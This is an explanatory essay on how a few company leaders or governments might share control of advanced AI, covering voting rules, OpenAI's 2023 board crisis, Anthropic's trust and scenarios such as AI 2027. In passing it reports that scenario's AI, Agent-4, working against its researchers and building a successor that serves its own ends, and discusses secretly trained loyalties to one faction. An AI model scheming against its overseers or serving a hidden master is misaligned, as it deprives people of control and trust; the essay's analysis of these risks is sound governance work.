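# Can a few leaders share control of advanced AI? Power-sharing and mutual checks in a small group

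## What does sharing control of an advanced AI mean?

An advanced AI system is a computer program that can do many kinds of mental work that people do, such as writing software, planning and scientific research. A handful of companies build the most capable ones, which the industry calls frontier systems. The leaders of those companies, sometimes with government officials, decide what a system learns to do, whom it obeys and how people use it. The few people who make these decisions together for a powerful system are its controlling group. Power-sharing means that no member of that group can take the decisive actions alone.

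Political scientists have studied how small groups share power in juntas, politburos and ruling parties. These groups, like any ruler or chief executive, have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. If AI systems take over the work, that restraint weakens. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could seize a state, argues that even a dictator could then do without human supporters. The members of a group controlling the AI might then have only one another to restrain them.

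In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the case for states racing to build superintelligence, meaning an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if such a system would let one state overpower the armed forces of the others, it would also give the people who control it more power at home than democratic checks and balances could probably contain. They take the military advantage as a premise from those who favour racing, and do not defend it themselves. They also accept that rival states could probably keep pace if progress were gradual. Someone who expects gradual progress therefore has less reason to accept their conclusion, although a small group could still do a good deal of harm with a smaller lead.

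### The levers of control

Developers train an AI model by running a program that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model behaves roughly as they want. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study of how AI companies use their own systems internally, defines an AI system more broadly than a model. The definition covers the weights, the architecture (the layout of the calculation) and surrounding parts such as databases and prompts, because those parts strongly influence what the system can do. Control of a project built around such a system consists of six levers, which different people can hold.

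- Model weights. Whoever has a copy can run the model, or retrain it to drop its restrictions. Copying is cheap, so a group that loses a copy cannot vote to get it back.
- Computing power, or compute: the chips and data centres that training and running a model require. Often it belongs to somebody else. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had a contract worth $1.25 billion a month to supply compute to Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors.
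- The specification: the document that states the goals, rules and order of command that developers train a system to follow. Getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend is the problem of alignment. Someone who controls the training can also depart from the document on purpose and build in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or faction while the system appears to serve its official principals (the people or bodies whose instructions it is meant to follow).
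- The order of command, which settles whose instruction wins when two conflict. It normally forms part of the specification, but it deserves separate attention because it decides what the system does when members of the controlling group fall out.
- Deployment: the choice of who may use the system, for what purposes and with which safeguards.
- Access to logs, the records of what people asked the system to do and what it did. Members who cannot read the logs have a hard time knowing whether a colleague is misusing the system, and a member who can delete them can hide the misuse.

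A person needs several of these at once to run a system, but often only one to stop it. For example, the owner of a data centre can't run a model if someone else holds the weights, but can still stop it by switching off the machines.

Deployment is the lever that outsiders find hardest to observe. Stix and colleagues use the term internal deployment for making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to use the most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. Particular employees or executives could then have privileged access to a system more capable than anything on sale, possibly with fewer safeguards than a public version would have. A rule about public releases could therefore place almost no limits on a controlling group. Stix and colleagues concede that very little public information exists about how companies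 handle internal deployment, so their account is mostly a forecast.

### Formal authority and effective control

Formal authority is the right to decide, under a law, a charter or a contract. Effective control is the ability to make the decision happen. Suppose a company's charter allows its board to dismiss the chief executive, and the directors vote to dismiss her and to halt the company's most powerful system. None of the directors has a login for the data centre or knows which processes to stop. They need the head of security to close the chief executive's accounts and engineers to shut the system down. They may also need a cloud supplier to accept instructions from somebody new.

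With human staff, the vote will probably work, because employees generally know that the law is on the board's side and have their own careers to think of. If AI systems run the data centre and obey the chief executive first, the directors still have the same right, but they can neither run the system nor stop it. They can go to court, but the court will also need somebody able to carry out its order. A person can also have some effective control without any authority, as an engineer who has secretly copied the weights does.

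Company documents mostly describe formal authority, which at two frontier developers belongs to very few people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that companies file before selling shares to the public, an entity owned by its seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can decide how that entity votes. Their power is limited by a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported on the day of the listing. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly.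 It can only elect and remove directors, and must then rely on them to act.

SpaceX is closer to control by one person. Axios reported that Elon Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the company listed in June 2026, and SpaceX told investors in its *S-1/A* that he would be able to elect the entire board. Fortune (2026) described a rule that only the holders of one class of shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. He controls the votes of that class, so no one can remove him from either position without his consent.

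These figures cover only shareholder votes. A frontier developer also depends on engineers, suppliers of compute, customers and the governments of the countries where it operates, and much of the effective control still lies with people who are not in the voting tables. The worry is that advanced AI could make the engineers and other staff among them dispensable.

### Power-sharing, self-policing and outside checks

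A group can divide the power to act without giving its members much power to restrain one another. If two executives each hold half of the password that protects the model weights, neither can copy the weights alone, so they share that power. But splitting the password gives little protection if either of them can rewrite the specification without the other noticing.

In self-policing, members restrain one another, and no outside body can enforce the rules. Members might, for instance, read one another's logs and expel anyone who breaks the rules. This works only while the other members are willing and strong enough to act. An outside check comes from a body that the group does not appoint or control, such as a court, a legislature or an independent auditor. A judge, for example, can order the group to produce its logs and punish a refusal without any member's support.

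Real institutions often fall somewhere between the two. Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies set up an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and tiers of access based on what each employee needs. If the company's leaders choose the board's members and can replace them, the company is still policing itself, though with more formal procedures. Stix and colleagues also recommend that companies share information about internal systems with government agencies. This would help an outside check work, but an agency that is only allowed to read reports can't block a company's decisions.

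Anthropic's trust is a harder case. The company intends it to be independent, with trustees who have no financial stake in the outcome. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the registration statement, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If that is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while enough employees are unwilling to side with them, which makes it a stronger check than a promise among seven colleagues but a weaker one than a court.

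Secrecy tends to remove outside checks before it weakens the checks that members of a controlling group have on one another. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would require fast, secret development without public input. In such a race, the group's members could still watch one another, but legislators and auditors might not know what to ask about.

### How a small group can fail

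One-man rule means that the rest of the group can no longer stop or remove one member. Collusion means that members keep their bargain with one another but abuse people outside the group. Deadlock means that members block one another and fail to make necessary decisions. Collusion is easy to overlook because it looks like success from inside the group. Nobody seizes power, every vote follows the rules, and the victims have no say in the group's decisions.

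A designer who fixes one of these failures can cause another. Suppose a committee of five must approve every major use of a powerful AI system. (In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, a joint committee of company executives and government officials is in a similar position.) The committee uses k-of-n approval, which means an action needs the consent of at least k of the n members. Here n is 5, and the designer has to choose k.

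Suppose each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a necessary action, such as shutting down a faulty system, and a 20% chance of going along with an abuse, such as spying on political opponents. These percentages are invented, and only the pattern matters. If p is the chance that one member agrees, the chance that at least k of the five agree is the sum, for every j from k to 5, of C(5, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(5 − j), where C(5, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of five.

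| Approvals required | Necessary action passes | Abuse passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 67.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 26.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.03% |

If k is 1, any member can act alone, so control isn't shared. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates abuse, but it also blocks about four in ten of the actions the committee should take. The committee will then feel pressure to give its chair emergency powers to break deadlocks. If the chair also decides what counts as an emergency, and can use the powers to change the order of command or remove colleagues, the chair could end up ruling alone.

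The table also depends on the strong assumption that the members decide independently. If the chair appoints the other four and can dismiss them, they may vote as the chair does. The abuse then passes with a probability of 20% for any k, because the chair alone decides the outcome.

Voting rules offer less protection when members collude. If an abuse would enrich or protect all five members, each might be 80% likely to agree to it. It would then pass 94% of the time under a three-vote rule and 33% of the time even under unanimity. Long terms in office and shared wealth may make members less afraid of one another, and so less tempted to strike first, but they also make collusion easier. Adding a member who answers to outsiders and has a veto would help against collusion but cause more deadlock.

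The effect of a deadlock depends on the default. A split vote leaves the system running if the committee must agree to stop it, but shuts it down if the committee must renew its permission every month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that if most of Anthropic's founders cannot agree on how to cast their controlling share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders, and that the share disappears once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The first rule gives the founders a reason to settle their differences, since otherwise those shareholders decide, but it also gives a founder who expects their support a reason to hold out. The rule applies to shareholder votes, which can wait for a ballot, whereas a decision to stop a running system may be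 too urgent to wait.

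## How could a small controlling group form?

A few people can come to share control of an advanced AI in at least three ways. The founders of a company can agree to divide power among themselves. A government can merge rival companies into one project and give their leaders seats on the body that runs it. Several states can also build a system together. In each case the participants give something up to get a share of control, and the value of that share depends largely on what they can still withhold afterwards.

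### A bargain among founders

Founders bargain early, before they have built anything worth seizing. The company needs their skills, and any of them can leave. None of them knows who will be strongest in ten years, so each has some reason to accept rules that would restrain whoever it is. Anthropic's seven co-founders have an arrangement of this kind, in which four of them can decide how their joint shares vote.

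OpenAI's founders argued about the same problem. Ilya Sutskever wrote to his co-founders Elon Musk and Sam Altman that they should not create "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". The email became public in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as a sign of how long people in the industry have discussed the danger.

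Such a bargain is weak because it binds only the people who made it. Training frontier systems costs far more than founders can pay, so they need investors and suppliers of compute, who may want a say too. The founders' power also becomes less equal over time, because whoever runs the company day to day gets to know the staff and the systems, while the others may be left with little more than their votes.

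### A merger under a government

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario about the near future of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, drawing on trend data and expert interviews. It is useful here because it works through the steps by which rivals might end up on one committee, though a scenario is not evidence that events will go this way.

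A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the field. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, does much of the company's research, and some of the human researchers suspect that it is working against them. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. White House officials already fear that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, and they now expand an existing contract to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. The officials also consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust, but the human staff still have real power, and the officials back off when employees protest.

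The committee then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the members vote 6 to 4 to continue, Agent-4 builds a successor that serves its own ends, and AI systems eventually wipe out humanity. In the other, they vote 6 to 4 to slow down, partly because of public pressure and partly out of their own fear. Two changed votes would turn one result into the other. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, notes in its summary that the people voting stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

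A simple majority seems to be enough in both endings. If slowing down had needed seven votes, the same split would have left Agent-4 running.

OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown, and in November the President looks for a way to protect the project. He negotiates with the heads of the other American AI companies, who want to keep their power and rate OpenBrain's safety record lower than OpenBrain does. They accept a soft nationalisation, in which the government takes charge of their AI work without a hostile seizure, in return for concessions, including a place in the merged project. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their compute. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing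 power from 20% to 50%. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, this is legally and politically possible only because the rival leaders cooperate by bringing no lawsuits and accepting token payments for their chips.

The merger is a risky trade for those leaders. Each gains a seat, which is formal authority, but gives up most of the effective control that came from having chips, staff and the threat of a lawsuit, and that control was why the government wanted a deal. In the story, the leaders who have thought least about superintelligence end up with titles that will matter less within months. A more careful executive would presumably have asked to keep something the project could not run without.

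The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The two sides are roughly equal in number, but the government side is probably stronger because the President oversees the whole structure, commands the armed forces, and could dismiss many of the other officials on the committee. If those officials vote with him, he has about half the votes. The members agree on rules for changing the specification and reading one another's logs.

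### Why no member strikes first

By this stage, a few of the people involved are fantasising about taking over the world. The specification is vague about whose orders take priority, although it seems to put the company's leaders at the top, and this gives them an opportunity. A handful of executives and security staff could try to train a secret loyalty into the next system.

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, nobody gives the AI a hidden loyalty, for several reasons. Some of the people who could do it don't want to. Others worry that their allies would lose their nerve and betray them, and that the AI systems might betray them too. They might also well be caught. They would have to fool the alignment researchers, who are busy trying to save everyone's lives, including the plotters'. OpenBrain has also just switched to Safer-1, a model that reasons in readable English, so researchers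 who read its reasoning to look for hidden goals could also find a hidden loyalty. The would-be plotters decide to wait for a better opportunity.

Most of these restraints don't last long, even on the scenario's own timetable. By January 2028 OpenBrain has a model that does what its developers intend, which removes much of the reason to distrust the AI. The next model, in February, no longer reasons in a way people can follow, and the developers depend on the older model to check it. Anyone planning a takeover still has reason to fear their allies, but only as long as they need allies to carry it out.

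Fear can also prompt a member to act first. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a member thinking he must act before the President secures the AIs' personal loyalty, while the President thinks much the same about the chief executive. Mistrust makes it hard to recruit accomplices but also makes waiting feel dangerous, so a plot that needs fifty people will probably fail, while one that needs two might go ahead. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the main struggle for power would most likely have played out during 2028, and that the committee might purge some of its own members. The restraint they describe in November 2027 could therefore end within about a year.

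### How far to trust the scenario

AI 2027 is meant as a forecast, not a recommendation, and Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they hope the events it depicts never happen. They first wrote the ending that seemed most plausible to them, in which the committee races ahead. They then returned to the same vote and wrote the slowdown ending, the likeliest path they could find to a future where humans stay in control. They describe it as a best guess at muddling through, with some luck and with "virtuous people winning power struggles". A committee that fell apart in its first month, or lost control of its AI, would hardly have suited that purpose, so the committee's success in this ending offers limited reassurance about how a real one would fare.

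Other writers have also expected governments to step in. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, an earlier essay, forecast some form of US government project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do the full range of human mental work) by 2027 or 2028. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* includes an invented story in which the US government, fearing that China will overtake the United States, consolidates all American AI development in Project Fortress. Kokotajlo and colleagues link to *Situational Awareness*, and the Project Fortress story is only an illustration, so these are not three independent forecasts.

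The merger in *AI 2027* would also be unusual. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* points out that armed forces depend on electricity, explosives, steel and computing, yet governments mostly buy these from private firms, because large-scale nationalisation is expensive and they don't need it to keep secrets or stay ahead. This is a good reason to doubt that a merger is the default. It is a weaker reason in the case that worries Kokotajlo and colleagues, where one company's system might overpower the state, because no steelmaker ever had that power.

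### What the forecasters would prefer

In July 2026 the same organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a recommendation called *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 under a scheme called Plan A. Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Governments should buy time by preventing AI systems from improving themselves at runaway speed. Companies should publish their AI research, which Kokotajlo told Axios means "everything but the model weights" (Axios, *First look*). Other companies and countries should be able to catch up. And progress should be reversible, so that if the deal collapses, the data centres built since it began are destroyed and nobody can race faster than before.

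Plan A is nearly the opposite of the 2027 committee, which protects its lead by pooling the rivals' chips in one project. Plan A keeps the projects separate and deliberately gives up the lead. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he thinks a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes the plan's reasoning that oligarchy or dictatorship is much less likely if many companies in many countries have similarly powerful systems. The reviewer is about 70% confident that the plan would produce such a world.

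Scott Alexander, who worked on both scenarios, explains the mechanics in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can audit. The planners estimate that this would cover at least 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project running on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Each country still regulates its own companies, but both governments raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same time and by the same amount.

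Plan A therefore still leaves control with a small group, in this case two governments. They decide how capable anyone's AI may be, and other countries take part as observers with almost no vote. But neither government runs the other's systems, and each can see what the other is doing.

A staff member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argues in *Total research transparency would be nice* that full openness would make secret loyalties much harder to insert. But it would also force very powerful companies to give up their most valuable secrets, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. The plan's own estimate of the chance of anything like it happening is 5% to 20%. Alexander also says that the story simply assumes American leaders will make wise decisions, while everyone else behaves realistically. The plan is better used as a standard for judging other plans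 than as a prediction.

### A coalition of states

The diplomats in *AI 2027* discuss merging American and Chinese research into one international project. They reach no agreement, because neither side wants to be seen giving in or believes it could verify the other's honesty. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a coalition mainly of democracies, which might be easier to assemble. He presents the proposal as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong.

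His draft treaty names nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter to the supply of advanced chips. Members would stop training frontier systems outside the project. The United States would get 52% of the votes, and most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as deployment, the release of model weights and the basic content of the specification, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

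MacAskill argues that a coalition is less likely than a single democracy to turn authoritarian, because its members will probably demand checks and balances. He gives two reasons. Each country will fear that the others might disempower it. Also, few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want to be one than a single leader picked at random.

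The argument about the median holds when every leader has one vote. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of wanting authoritarian power. The chance that at least five want it is about 0.09%. But the votes in MacAskill's design are weighted, and the United States, with 52% of them, wins every ordinary decision alone. The American president is therefore the median voter on those decisions, and the chance that the median voter wants authoritarian power is 10%.

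The check therefore rests on the rule for major decisions, where the United States would need at least five of the other eight founders. The two-thirds vote may protect less than it appears to, because MacAskill sets aside 23% of the project's shares for later investors, including companies, which get no votes. If companies bought all of these shares, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, and would pass the two-thirds test by itself. The head count of founders would then be the only remaining check. The protection would also depend on who decides which questions are major. If access to logs or the choice of security staff counted as ordinary business, the United States could gain much of the effective control without ever losing a vote.

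Fear gives a country a motive to demand checks but not the power to obtain them. It can even weaken the country's bargaining position, since a government that expects to be helpless outside the project has good reason to join on poor terms. MacAskill thinks allies do have leverage, because they can share the costs, supply talent, and threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines or sell them to China instead. He advises them to form a bloc before they negotiate with Washington. Alexander, by contrast, describes the places outside America and China that make advanced chips as client states "kept on very short leashes", and thinks no other country can do much with AI.

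MacAskill also suggests that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up so little. That makes agreement more likely, but it also means the allies would get little protection.

Much depends on when the bargaining happens. Before anyone has a decisive lead, a refusal to sell chip-making machines threatens years of American growth. Once the United States is a few months from a system that could overpower its rivals, the same refusal may come too late, because the chips already in its data centres will keep working. Unfortunately, political will may not develop until this leverage has weakened. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders believe that AI is about to improve very rapidly, though he doubts they will believe this. In that situation, allies might make more extreme threats, including attacks on data centres, but they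 would also have less time for ordinary economic pressure to work.

A leader might still choose to share control for reasons that don't depend on allied leverage. Alexander expects China to accept Plan A because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Kokotajlo argues that America would have reason to offer one because AI endangers the country that has it. The systems may turn on their makers, and superintelligence could end American democracy from within. The threat to democracy, however, should persuade legislators and voters more than a president who expects to be the one giving the orders.

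Bargaining early also creates a commitment problem, because a country that promises to share power before it leads may no longer want to keep that promise once it does. To address this, MacAskill proposes putting half of the project's data centres outside the United States, giving all the founders access to kill switches, and encrypting the weights so that unlocking them takes two-thirds of the founders. He concedes that Washington might refuse the kill switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If each founder owned the chips on its own territory, the United States would still have half the project's computing power after every ally had destroyed its chips.

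## What has happened when AI companies tried to divide control?

Shared kill switches and divided keys are still proposals, but OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried to divide control through boards, committees and a trust. The hardest test of these arrangements came in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive and took him back within five days. Anthropic's trust has not faced a comparable test, so judging it mostly means reading its rules and considering who would obey them.

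### The founders' quarrel at OpenAI

OpenAI began partly as an attempt to stop one company from getting to advanced AI first. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The founders announced OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. Altman's message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails made public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts.

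The quarrel started over money. According to OpenAI's account, the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. In July, Ilya Sutskever estimated that AGI might ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. A charity would have struggled to raise even that much, so the founders began to negotiate over a for-profit company and who would run it.

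Musk wanted to be chief executive and to appoint four directors at the start, while Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman would in effect have had one seat each. He wrote that he would control the company at first, but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or even 16 members. But all but one of the existing directors would have had to agree to each new member. Any two directors could therefore have blocked a newcomer, so his colleagues would have had to trust Musk, who would have appointed four, to let his majority shrink.

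Sutskever and Brockman objected on 20 September 2017, in an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good* quotes Sutskever's warning that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want such control, but they argued that he could still end up with it, whatever he intended at the time.

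Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that, in the same email, the two men told Altman they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the negotiations. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that they had not been fully honest themselves, and asked all four founders to meet that day. Musk replied that he had had enough, and that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit (his email is reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He left the board in February 2018.

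The founders restrained Musk before there was much to control. OpenAI needed its researchers more than it needed any particular donor, and Musk had no finished system that he could take away or run without them. But refusing him led OpenAI to lose a major backer and later turn to Microsoft, which gained a good deal of leverage of its own. The doubts about Altman did not lead to any special protection against him. He became chief executive in 2019, and only the nonprofit's directors could dismiss him. He was one of them.

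### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. It had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the three outsiders made a majority of four. They said that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board, but gave almost no details. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

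Formally, no one could do much about it. The nonprofit's board controlled the business, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission. Investors had no vote on who sat on the board, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on it.

But the directors needed other people to keep the company running, and most of those people wanted Altman back. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. They had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale looked doubtful without him. The investors could also refuse to put in more money later.

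Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable. It supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. It offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and then to any colleague who followed them. The staff could therefore leave OpenAI and resume roughly the same work at Microsoft, which would still supply the chips.

The directors had no comparable alternative. Mira Murati, their first choice as interim chief executive, sided with Altman, and they replaced her within two days. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected a proposal that month to merge the two companies. A merger could have given the board the new management team and hundreds of researchers it lacked. By Monday even Sutskever had signed the employees' letter.

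OpenAI announced Altman's return late on 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Altman regained his own seat in March 2024, after a law firm's review found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal.

This is the only case in which directors used their power to dismiss against the person it was meant to restrain, and the attempt failed. The directors' last threat was to let the company fall apart. Toner reportedly told executives that doing so could be consistent with OpenAI's mission, but such a threat works only if people expect the board to carry it out, and evidently they did not.

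One explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. They asked hundreds of people to accept the loss of a popular leader, and probably of a lot of money, without telling them what he had done. Fortune (2023) described a Reuters report from that week that several researchers had written to the board about a new AI that they said could threaten humanity. Some staff thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough. It is still unclear whether the letter influenced the vote. If the directors were acting on a danger, they did not explain this to the engineers whose support they needed.

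The less comfortable explanation is that staff would have left even if they had been given good reasons, because they had valuable shares and an offer from Microsoft. One episode can't settle which explanation is right. But it does show that employees' power to refuse can protect a leader as well as restrain one, so whether staff will act as a check on a chief executive depends on whose side they are likely to take.

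The board could still dismiss Altman after the crisis. He also gave up his board seat for about four months and accepted an investigation. But any director who later considered dismissing him would have known how the last attempt ended.

### OpenAI's structure since 2025

OpenAI later decided it needed a more ordinary corporate structure to raise capital. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, reviewed the plan for more than a year alongside California's attorney general. She withdrew her objections in October 2025, after OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge.

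The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace any of them at any time. The Foundation's board consists of Altman and seven independent directors, and Taylor chairs it. The Foundation owns only about a quarter of the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), so its control comes from its power to appoint and replace directors rather than from the size of its stake.

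The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, this power includes halting a model's release. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, heads the committee. He attends the business's board meetings and receives all the safety and security information its directors get.

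The agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) also requires the business's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring, counts this as the most important of 20 concessions. But a violation would be hard to prove. OpenAI has long argued that it needs large amounts of capital to fulfil its mission, so a director who wants to release a profitable model can usually describe the decision in terms of the mission.

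The committee's position has two weaker points. First, rules about releases do not cover internal deployment. The committee's power to require other safety measures may cover it, but only if read broadly. Second, the same people can sit on both boards. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reproduces the condition that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must not serve on the board of the business. The Foundation's board has eight people, so up to six could still serve on both and would then be supervising themselves.

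Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman is a counterexample, though its reversal within five days tends to support Weissman's point. There is no public report that the committee has halted a release against Altman's wishes.

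The attorneys general have done better. They could make OpenAI change a plan its leaders preferred because OpenAI wanted their consent, and because they belong to no faction inside the company and do not depend on it for their jobs. They lost some of this leverage once they consented, but *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* lists duties that continue: members of the nonprofit's board must report to the attorneys general twice a year, senior people at the business must report every quarter, and OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before it restricts the nonprofit's rights. The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions.

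### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves from a charity. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, the reversal of the 2025 restructuring and Altman's removal from the leadership.

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. Nine jurors in Oakland took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. He had three years to claim that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and two years to claim unjust enrichment. Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but OpenAI replied that a founder so close to its early workings should have known much sooner. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

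This attempt to remove Altman failed too, although the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had done anything wrong. The case illustrates a problem with relying on former members to enforce a group's original bargain. Musk had the money and the motive to sue, but by then he owned a competitor, so OpenAI's lawyers could present the case as sabotage. Someone with less money would have had fewer ulterior motives, but also much less chance of getting to a jury.

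The lawsuit was useful in one way, because it forced OpenAI to hand over emails from 2017. The public learned how the founders had argued about one-man control about seven years after they wrote the emails.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and divided control of their new company by letting an outside body choose most of its directors. That body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has places for five trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes them as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic pays them only for their time.

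Existing trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose new ones "in consultation with the company", according to Anthropic's announcement of the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Trustees serve one-year terms, so a trustee who wants to stay on needs the votes of fellow trustees. The consultation also gives the executives whom the trust is supposed to watch at least an informal say. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* named the other members in July 2026 as Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, with a fifth trustee to follow.

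The trust elects and removes its four directors through a special share, Class T. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the board's members as of 7 October 2026.

| Seats | Who elects them | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Common shareholders | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| 1 | Preferred shareholders | Yasmin Razavi |
| 4 | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one seat vacant |

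The vacancy, left when Jay Kreps resigned in May, mattered because the trust's three appointees could only tie with the other three directors. loops points out that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. If the board had split along those lines over a question such as whether to delay a model, Amodei's side would have won. The trust could have broken the deadlock by filling the seat, but as of that date it had left the seat empty for about five months.

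Under the structure in Anthropic's registration statement, the founders' joint share normally decides who fills the three seats that the trust does not control. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the trust and its trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. To stop Amodei from misusing a system, the trustees would first have to find out about the misuse. They would then need to persuade or replace their four directors, who would have to vote together. Finally, the company's staff would have to carry out the decision, which OpenAI's staff did not do after its directors voted.

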